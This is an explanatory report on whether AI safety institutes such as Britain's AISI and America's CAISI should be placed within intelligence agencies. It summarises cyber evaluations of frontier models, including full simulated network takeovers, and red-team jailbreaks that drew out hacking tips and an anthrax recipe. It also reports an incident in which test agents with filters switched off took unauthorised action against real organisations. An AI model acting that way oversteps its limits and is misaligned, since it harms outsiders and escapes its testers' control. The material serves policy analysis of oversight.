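# Whether AI safety institutes should sit within national security and intelligence agencies

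## What AI safety institutes do and how closely they can be tied to security services

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain launched the first one on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and the United States was setting up its own at the same time. By May 2026, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They study what these models could help someone do, such as break into a company's network or make a chemical weapon, and what the models might do unprompted.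 Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop.

The security services (intelligence, signals and defence agencies) also deal with network attacks and weapons every day, and much of what they know is secret. Governments therefore have to decide how closely to tie the new institutes to them. Some people would put model testing inside the security services, while others would keep it in a separate civilian body. Britain chose a middle option at the start, a civilian institute with formal ties to the agencies.

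### The British and American institutes

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the first tasks of Britain's institute, AISI, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI was to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on making them safe, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The department said that AISI is not a regulator, is not responsible for companies' decisions to release models, and does not certify any model as safe. Its early evaluations were to cover misuse by criminals and other hostile actors, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control.

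The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its remit changed along with its name. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, informed Parliament in *AI Security Institute*.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still placed AISI in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). By November AISI's official page listed it as part of the Cabinet Office. The minister for AI also works from there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). An Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, also created in July, has its own AI taskforce, which causes some of the confusion about AISI's department.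 Dunlop complained in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between the two offices. The Cabinet Office is a civilian department, but it has long housed the National Security Secretariat, so AISI is now closer to the officials who coordinate the security services than it was before.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's civilian agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new focus on security vulnerabilities and urged lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority. By October 2026 it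 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov reported that this change followed an executive order telling agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. This report uses "CAISI" and "AI" below, whatever the date.

CAISI's tasks differ in emphasis from AISI's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It examines foreign adversaries' models for back doors and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It is also supposed to guard American companies against burdensome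 regulation abroad. That duty is unusual for a testing laboratory and suggests how much a parent department's interests can shape one.

AISI is much larger than CAISI. It had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, and in October the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year, according to The Indian Express, but it had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

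### One evaluation from start to finish

The British government defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that matter for safety. An evaluation has no pass mark. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because AISI published the results in some detail.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's review of 2025 mentions a research partnership with Google DeepMind and wider agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which commit the companies to work with AISI. Its US counterpart, CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it signed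 new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers also benefit from these agreements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements with both institutes as joint research on how to test, with the government supplying national security expertise that Microsoft lacks.

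Testing by outsiders before a model's public release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The testers often receive a version that the public never will, with the safeguards reduced or removed, because they can learn little about a model's skill at writing attack code if it refuses to write any. Outside evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. With a few days, they can run standard tests but can hardly design new ones. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because it feared the model's hacking ability, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing.

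Removing safeguards has its own dangers. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, as it often does. It later tightened the security of its testing systems, according to posts on AISI's *Blog* (2026). Critics of any given placement can therefore question the institute's ability to contain models, as well as the developer's.

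*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps together. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

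AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the simulated network has no active defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

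These measurements go out of date quickly. Three months later AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published their results within a week of its release. By then four publicly released models had completed "The Last Ones", the best in 7 attempts out of 10, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did so once in 10. The institutes also tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, where the most serious outcome is that an attacker can run any code they like. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

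AISI also attacks the models' safeguards directly. In the spring of 2026, its red team, which plays the attacker, spent about six hours getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Another system gave a recipe for anthrax after an algorithm had sent it thousands of questions.

AISI shares different results with developers, government and the public. It tells the developer about specific weaknesses, which the developer tries to fix before reporting back. In a March 2026 answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies then addressed before release. Government departments receive AISI's insights on threats to critical infrastructure, and the security agencies work with AISI to prepare for new threats. The public gets a report. The report on Mythos Preview came out six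 days after Anthropic's announcement. It ended with practical advice for organisations and directed them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency.

### GCHQ and the NSA

That agency is GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, which gathers intelligence by intercepting communications and getting into foreign computer systems. It has also had a protective task since 1919, when the British government founded its predecessor to advise departments on the security of their own codes as well as to study the codes of foreign powers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is the public-facing side of the protective work. It advises companies, public bodies and citizens, and helps when attacks succeed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter AI Security Institute* describes the NCSC as the national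 technical authority for cyber security, including the cyber security of AI. GCHQ has both tasks because they draw on the same skill. People who can break ciphers know best how to recognise a secure one, and an agency that watches foreign hackers can warn their targets.

The American equivalent of GCHQ is the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. It has gathered foreign signals intelligence since 1952, and it also protects the government's classified and military systems. As at GCHQ, the reason for combining the two jobs is that the people who make the nation's codes learn from those who break other nations' codes. The NSA's protective side serves a narrower group than the NCSC does, because advice to civilian agencies and private companies falls mainly to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security. This division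 is less clear for AI. ExecutiveGov reported that the NSA's centre for AI security worked with CAISI and CISA on voluntary guidance for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. President Trump went further in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the NSA now leads on testing models for cyber capability.

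The agencies' double task both helps and hinders a tester of AI models. They know what a serious attack requires, but they also have a use for some of the weaknesses that a test might find.

### A scale of placement

People who argue for "closer ties" or "independence" often mean different arrangements. A six-step scale helps distinguish them.

1. No link: the institute and the security services have no standing arrangement, and the services learn of its work from what it publishes.
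2. Exchange of information: each side regularly passes the other findings, warnings or advice, but does its testing with its own people.
3. Seconded or cleared staff: people on loan from the security services work inside the institute, or the institute's own staff hold clearances that let them read secret material.
4. Joint testing in classified facilities: staff of the institute and of the security services test models together, in buildings and on computers approved for secret work.
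5. Steering by a security body: a security body sets the institute's priorities or directs its testing, while the institute remains outside that body.
6. Full absorption: the institute is a unit of a security service, under that service's director and secrecy rules.

An institute's position is the highest step it has reached on a lasting basis, even if it skipped some lower ones. For example, a committee of security officials could steer an institute whose staff have never seen a classified document. Those who want testing inside the security services want full absorption. Supporters of a separate civilian body would accept exchanging information at most. The middle camp favors ties somewhere between these two, but its members disagree about how close they should be.

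The scale has one weakness, which is that it squeezes four things into a single line. "Placement" can refer to any of them:

- The parent department pays the institute, employs its staff and supplies the minister who answers for it. This is what changed for AISI in July 2026.
- The reporting line determines who can give the institute orders and who hears its results first. It need not run through the parent. While AISI still belonged to the science department, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.
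- Secrecy rules govern what staff may publish or tell a colleague abroad. One institute can live under two sets. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, yet its agreements with developers also provide for tests in classified settings, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.
- Sources of knowledge are the places where testers learn what a real attack or a working weapon involves. AISI gets part of this from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, which works with it on the scientific capabilities of models that could serve both peaceful and military ends.

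The four can vary independently. The NCSC is wholly part of an intelligence agency but regularly publishes advice. AISI has always had a civilian parent department but draws some of its staff from intelligence agencies; its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In 2023 the British government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". If that is right, it is a strong reason to give an institute access to secret knowledge. It does not directly support moving the institute to another department, and anyone who proposes such a move has to show that the institute would not get the knowledge without it.

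### Where six bodies sit

The table gives the position of six bodies at the end of 2026. Britain and the United States have published the most about their bodies' ties to security services. The other four entries are less precise because they are based mainly on how governments set the bodies up.

| Body | Parent | Position on the scale | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Cabinet Office | Seconded or cleared staff | Staff from intelligence agencies; regular work with the NCSC and defence scientists |
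| United States: CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Joint testing in classified facilities | Agreements with developers provide for classified tests with other agencies |
| France: INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | None of its own; a grouping of existing public bodies | Steering by a security body | The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it, together with the economy ministry |
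| Japan: AI Safety Institute | A public agency for information technology, under the economy ministry | Exchange of information | Security and defence officials take part in coordination between ministries |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | The innovation ministry | Exchange of information | Civilian research programme, with cyber security among its subjects |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission | No link | The EU has no signals agency, and national security stays with member states |

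The British entry could be one step too low. AISI and the defence laboratory assess models together, and if they do so in classified facilities, which seems plausible for work on weapons, then AISI belongs beside CAISI. The American arrangement varies by subject, which the single entry does not show. CAISI brings in evaluators from across the government through a group of specialists, the TRAINS Taskforce, which counts as joint testing. The NSA now leads on cyber capability, so on that subject the United States has moved closer to steering by a security body.

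France ranks highest in the table, but its form of steering is milder than the label suggests. The secretariat in charge coordinates policy for the prime minister and does no spying, and France's cyber defence agency, which is part of INESIA, has no spying role either. By contrast, an American institute directed by the NSA would answer to an agency that also breaks into foreign systems. Canada's institute is the hardest of the others to place, and could arguably be classed as "no link". The EU's AI Office fits the definition of an institute only loosely, because it both studies general-purpose models and enforces the Union's rules on them.

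## The case for placing evaluation inside the security services

Almost nobody has publicly asked for full absorption, the top step of the scale. The nearest thing to such a request came in May 2026 from Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, who advises the president on cyber security. He pitched a centre for evaluating new AI models within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees America's spy agencies, as Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, recounted. Other officials and ministers, American and British, have supplied parts of the argument while asking for less. Put together, it runs like this:

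1. The gravest risks from frontier models are attacks by hostile states and criminals.
2. Nobody can judge how much a model adds to those attacks without intelligence on what the attackers can already do.
3. The security services already have the cleared staff and secure buildings that such testing needs.
4. Dangerous findings, and the models themselves, need the same protection as state secrets.
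5. A security service has the standing and the budget to make ministers act on a warning.
6. Therefore a security service should run the evaluations.

### The argument step by step

British ministers have made the argument about attacks most forcefully. When Kyle (2025) explained AISI's new name to Parliament, he wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend for 18 months. The security minister, Jarvis (2026), said in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* that the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the previous year's number. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that hostile states, including Russia, Iran and China, carried out most of them.

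Anthropic's Mythos then made the argument urgent. The model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and American security officials concluded that intelligence agencies must evaluate such systems before release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. If a model can do much of the work of a state's hacking unit, testing it resembles assessing a foreign weapon, which governments do not leave to a standards agency. The obvious objection is that some risks come from the models themselves, with no hostile state or criminal behind them, as Kyle also warned in his letter.

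The claim about threat intelligence goes back to the founding of Britain's institute. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). A test score alone does not show how dangerous a model is. If a model can write working attack code for the controllers in a water plant, the danger depends on whether the likely attackers can already write such code or whether this was the step holding them back. An agency that reads the attackers' messages may know. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, made a version of this argument in 2023, when he announced an AI security centre at the agency. He wanted it to bring insights from foreign intelligence into evaluation methods (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But intelligence on hackers is little help with biological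 and chemical weapons, which, as Uren points out, are not the NSA's field.

The most vivid evidence for using the agencies' own staff and buildings comes from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said the NSA's director told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems" (Defense One, 2026). This account is second-hand, and it is unclear what counted as breaking in or how much help the model had. Still, if it is even roughly right, somebody tried the model on real classified systems, and AISI's simulated network is no substitute for those. Only people with clearances can run a test like that or read the full result. A civilian institute would have to borrow the systems and the rooms, and get its staff through vetting. But vetting reduces the pool of experts, since British clearance rules can keep those without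 a long history of residence out of classified work, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

Secrecy would protect both the tests and the models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the NSA's new role but grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Testers may also work with a version without safeguards, which would be worth even more to a thief. According to Breaking Defense, Nakasone worried about theft of American AI in 2023, and he housed his centre in the NSA's existing cyber security operation because he saw AI security as "principally a cybersecurity responsibility". DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes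 national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a directive from President Trump in June 2026 told agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

An advocate could also cite AISI's lapse in a cyber test, when its agents acted against real organisations, though there is no evidence that GCHQ would have contained them better. A civilian body can also keep secrets. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI already withholds much of its research from the public and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

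The best argument for the remaining claim, about standing, is CAISI's recent history. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to pull back its most advanced models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, yet its evaluations had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre hired a director in April and lost him within days. His successor left after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It is hard to imagine a White House treating the NSA so casually, because a president who ignores the NSA's director before an attack will have to explain why, while one who ignores a small laboratory inside a standards agency takes little political risk.

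Yet Britain's much better-funded institute is civilian too, and Transformer credits it with more influence across its government than CAISI has. The Budget that gave AISI its extra £120 million put £70 million into a new vulnerability centre at the NCSC, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). GCHQ as a whole spends far more than AISI, but the Treasury has not ignored civilian testers. CAISI's weakness may come more from its small budget and political neglect than from being outside the security services.

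The five premises give uneven support to the conclusion. A civilian institute could get threat intelligence, cleared staff and secure rooms through the kind of secondments and joint testing that AISI and CAISI already use. Advocates of absorption therefore also need to argue that intelligence shared with outsiders arrives late and incomplete, which the officials rarely say explicitly. Agencies decide who needs to know their secrets, and an outside tester may not know what to ask for. A tester who sits beside the analysts hears that a criminal group has changed its methods and can alter the test that week. This is probably the best reason to prefer absorption to closer ties, but it depends on how offices work in practice, and nobody seems to have published a comparison that would settle it.

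### Who has asked for what

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, resisted Cairncross's proposal. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described an administration "sharply split" over the plan. Cairncross's office then reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have dangerous hacking skills. Cairncross and other officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the order took effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The security side thus gained the lead on one risk, but CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department and went on testing models.

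Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shared that win, since he too had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation. After Mythos appeared, he feared for critical infrastructure and the financial system, and thought the government was responding too slowly. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that he blamed Cairncross. His complaint about a security official counts against the expectation that such officials move faster than civilian ones.

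Intelligence officials have mostly asked for access to AI models or for attention to AI. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants his agency to have access to all the models on the market because of what the newest ones can do. An agency can have that access without employing any of CAISI's staff. Eastern Eye reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's AI task force, has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and said a government should understand and manage it. This is a reason to take AI seriously, but it leaves open who should test it.

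An unnamed source told the Washington Post that some people in the intelligence community want testing to be mandatory, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). But Congress could also give a civilian institute the power to require testing, so mandatory testing does not depend on placing evaluation inside the security services.

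Sympathetic outsiders also support only a shared role for the agencies. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, but he wanted the Commerce Department involved too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Uren, who writes a cyber security newsletter, thought Cairncross's proposal made "a lot of sense" given the agencies' expertise, but concluded that the agencies should not have sole control of model assessment because AI affects far more than security.

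In Britain, no minister, official or adviser appears to have called for moving AISI into GCHQ. Ian Hogarth chaired both AISI and its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, in 2023, the taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests so that companies would not be judging their own systems. The taskforce said it had drawn its advisory board from both AI research and national security because several of the risks involved security. The board later included GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and a deputy national security adviser, the AI Security Institute reported in 2024. When the institute changed its name in 2025, Hogarth said it had focused on security "from the start" and welcomed a deeper partnership with the national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

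In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced AISI's new name and described its staff as scientists who build on the NCSC's expertise. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, ministers told the NCSC and AISI to work out together how to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. British ministers therefore accept most of the premises of the case for placing evaluation inside the security services, but they have never concluded that it belongs there.

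### The National Cyber Security Centre as a model

The best precedent for placing evaluation inside the security services is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Before 2016, a British company under cyber attack might have to deal with GCHQ's information security arm, a Cabinet Office response team called CERT-UK, or infrastructure protection advisers who answered to MI5, the domestic security service. In November 2015 George Osborne, then chancellor, complained of an "alphabet soup" of agencies and announced a single centre where companies could get advice and one team would handle serious attacks. The government put the centre under GCHQ's director because GCHQ already had the scarce skills and the secret knowledge of attackers.

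The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, needed companies to be willing to talk to it, and the government planned it little more than two years after Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed the scale of GCHQ's surveillance. The government therefore gave the centre its own name, chief executive and offices in central London, away from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. The centre publishes most of its advice and an annual review, and it has no power to fine anyone. Its staff can still draw on GCHQ's secret material. An AI institute on the same plan would keep its own head, name and published reports while answering to GCHQ's director, a much milder arrangement than most people picture when they hear "inside the intelligence services".

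The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a good record, with limits. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, credited an NCSC tool with blocking 54.5 million fake emails in a year. Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. The auditors could not tell whether the wider cyber strategy would meet its goals. In 2018 a parliamentary committee praised the centre but worried that demand for its services was exceeding its resources.

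In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government systems, even though departments had been able to call on the NCSC's advice for eight years. If the NCSC's standing as an arm of GCHQ is not enough to get departments to fix such gaps, an evaluation unit in GCHQ might not get ministers to act on a warning about a model either.

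None of these assessments compared the NCSC with a similar centre under a civilian parent, so they cannot show how much of its success is due to GCHQ. Among other countries, Australia and Canada put their public cyber centres inside their signals agencies in 2018, while Germany and France keep theirs separate from such agencies.

Admirers of the precedent also tend to overlook a difference in where the experts work. In 2016 most of Britain's cyber security expertise was already at GCHQ, and the merger brought smaller teams to it. The specialists in AI testing are already at AISI, so Osborne's rule of putting the work where the experts are would today leave it at AISI. The American case is a little different, because the NSA has had its own AI security centre since 2023. But according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, that centre serves national security systems and the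 defence industry, which is a much narrower task than testing models that anyone can use.

### What the case predicts

If the argument is right, it should show in three places.

One argument for placing evaluation inside a security agency is that developers would give the agency their models at least as early as they give them to a civilian institute, and with safeguards equally reduced, because the agency can protect what it receives and offer threat intelligence in return. The first evidence goes against this. In April 2026, British intelligence had access to Mythos through AISI, a civilian institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute over export controls.

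If threat intelligence improves evaluation, tests that draw on classified knowledge should reveal dangers that unclassified tests miss, or change which models are judged dangerous. The gap should be widest for cyberattacks and small or absent for loss of control, where the agencies have no special knowledge. If classified and unclassified tests keep ranking models in the same order, the premise about threat intelligence becomes much weaker.

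A security agency should be able to get the government to act sooner after receiving a model than an institute outside the security services could, because it can warn ministers and network defenders without first clearing secret material for outsiders. A fair benchmark to beat is AISI's report on Mythos Preview, which came out six days after Anthropic's announcement. The comparison has to include how ministers responded, because a fast classified warning that nobody acts on would count against the case.

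## The case for keeping evaluation in a civilian body

People who want evaluation in a civilian body worry mostly about what happens after a test, because the public lives with officials' decision to delay a model, restrict it or let it through. Most are researchers and lawyers outside government, and hardly any have published a plan for an institute with no links to the security services. They were reacting mainly to Britain's renaming of AISI in 2025 and the NSA's new role under Executive Order 14409. Some object to secrecy, while others object to the security framing, which ranks AI's risks by how much they threaten the state and which a civilian institute can also adopt.

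### Reasons the public can examine

President Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of his AI task force and appointed the Pentagon's chief technology officer to it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, objects to both choices because he thinks they turn model safety into a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He says in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that such decisions have "immense public consequence", so officials should explain them in public. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) also wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors, as well as public releases.

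American regulators usually disclose how they reach their decisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and bases standards on it. Hickok also cites drug approvals and environmental permits, where outsiders can comment on the rules and courts can later review the records. She found nothing similar in the NSA-led scheme. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Nobody can get the benchmark or the results through a freedom of information request. Even a developer's own engineers may not learn the threshold unless they hold a clearance.

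The comparison with cars is imperfect because nobody can use a crash-test report to cause crashes, whereas a full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers a better comparison, American export controls. For decades, the government has published the bit lengths and processor speeds at which its rules cover encryption and computers, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. De Mooy accepts security reviews before release as reasonable and would let the government classify its technical findings. But she wants it to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the longest time a review can take, and yearly figures on the outcomes. She also wants developers to get written reasons and a right of appeal.

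The NSA could do everything on that list. De Mooy's argument therefore favours a civilian tester only if intelligence agencies are unlikely to be that open. Hickok thinks they are unlikely to be, because the NSA's mission and culture rest on secrecy. That is plausible for the NSA, but not every part of a signals agency is so secretive. GCHQ's NCSC, for example, publishes most of its advice.

Free-market critics also object to secret evaluations. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security News Wire) that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If the criteria and the evaluators are both secret, people may suspect that a developer was approved as a favour or refused as a punishment. He would keep secret only what could help an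 attacker.

### Methods that other researchers can check

A narrower argument for civilian evaluation is that scientific findings become reliable when other people can repeat the tests or find mistakes in them. Hindustan Times reported that CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers because it is a civilian agency, and that analysts doubted this would continue if security agencies gained more control. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd (2026) wanted to protect CAISI's research role, partly because he thought its joint research helped companies and independent groups monitor frontier models themselves. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, so he supports this argument without wanting to keep them apart.

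Outside checks matter more in a young field like AI testing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so a tester could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Outsiders can spot this kind of flaw if they can see the method, though Kapoor was not discussing where an institute should sit. AISI's public report on Mythos Preview helped readers in this way by stating that the simulated network had no active defenders.

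Publication also has scientific drawbacks. Developers could train a model on published test questions, by accident or on purpose, and its later scores would mean little. Most outsiders still cannot repeat a test run on a version of a model without safeguards, because they will never get access to one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that the Defense Department appoint research centres it already funds, such as one run by MITRE, to assess the standards for evaluating frontier models. These centres could give a second opinion on tests that stay secret, but they would be less help to university researchers, who still could not see the evidence.

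### Harms that do not threaten the state

When Britain renamed AISI in February 2025, it also dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, criticised the change. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as calling national security "an essential duty of any government". He objected to what the government had left out, including AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He said that the public expects assurance about these harms too, and that it was unclear who would study them if AISI did not.

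Birtwistle also warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, citing scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ministers keen on AI might find this practical point harder to dismiss. Peter Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change".

Toh also worries that security is overshadowing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights in the United States. Hickok argues that the executive order treats misuse of data almost entirely as a matter of hacking and does not address the personal information that developers collected to train their models. Meanwhile, the NSA gets early access to those models. In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that governments still exempt the intelligence agencies from many rules on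 AI. It would be odd to rely on an exempt agency to find breaches of those rules, although another regulator could do that job.

None of this shows that a civilian parent would protect the wider agenda. AISI was in the science department when it narrowed its work. According to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), the same thing happened earlier in the United States. Oduro, who works on policy at the research institute Data & Society, attended the November 2023 workshop at which NIST, an agency that sets measurement standards, began to set up its AI safety institute. One proposed working group was called Society and Technology, and she asked for issues such as bias to run through all the groups. Instead, under President Biden, Society and Technology became the Safety & Security group.

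For Oduro, and largely for Birtwistle, the parent department matters less than the questions ministers want the institute to answer. If the NSA published every benchmark, that would largely satisfy Londoño and De Mooy, but it would do little for Birtwistle unless somebody also tested for bias.

### Testers who want the models for themselves

An intelligence agency that judges AI models may also want to use them. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants his agency to have access to every model. Defense One noted that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version on government computers, or getting one for security testing. In the first two cases, the agency would be a customer of the company whose product it is judging. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA already uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

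Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which defends the White House's secret framework, makes this interest plainer. It argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That head start could be valuable for attacking other countries' computers as well as for defence, and the columnist thinks the government would want to keep it private anyway. He may well be right about the strategy, but if the government reviews models to get a head start, the public learns rather little about its own safety from a favourable review.

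An agency's interest in a model could bias its verdict either way. It might overlook faults in a model it wants to deploy, or exaggerate a model's danger so that others have to wait and it keeps its advantage. Hickok points out that the NSA's new role lets it help decide which outside organisations get the most capable models early. Nobody has shown that the NSA has biased a verdict, but secret tests would make this hard for outsiders to detect. Their suspicion comes partly from cryptography, where critics accuse the NSA of having weakened a public standard.

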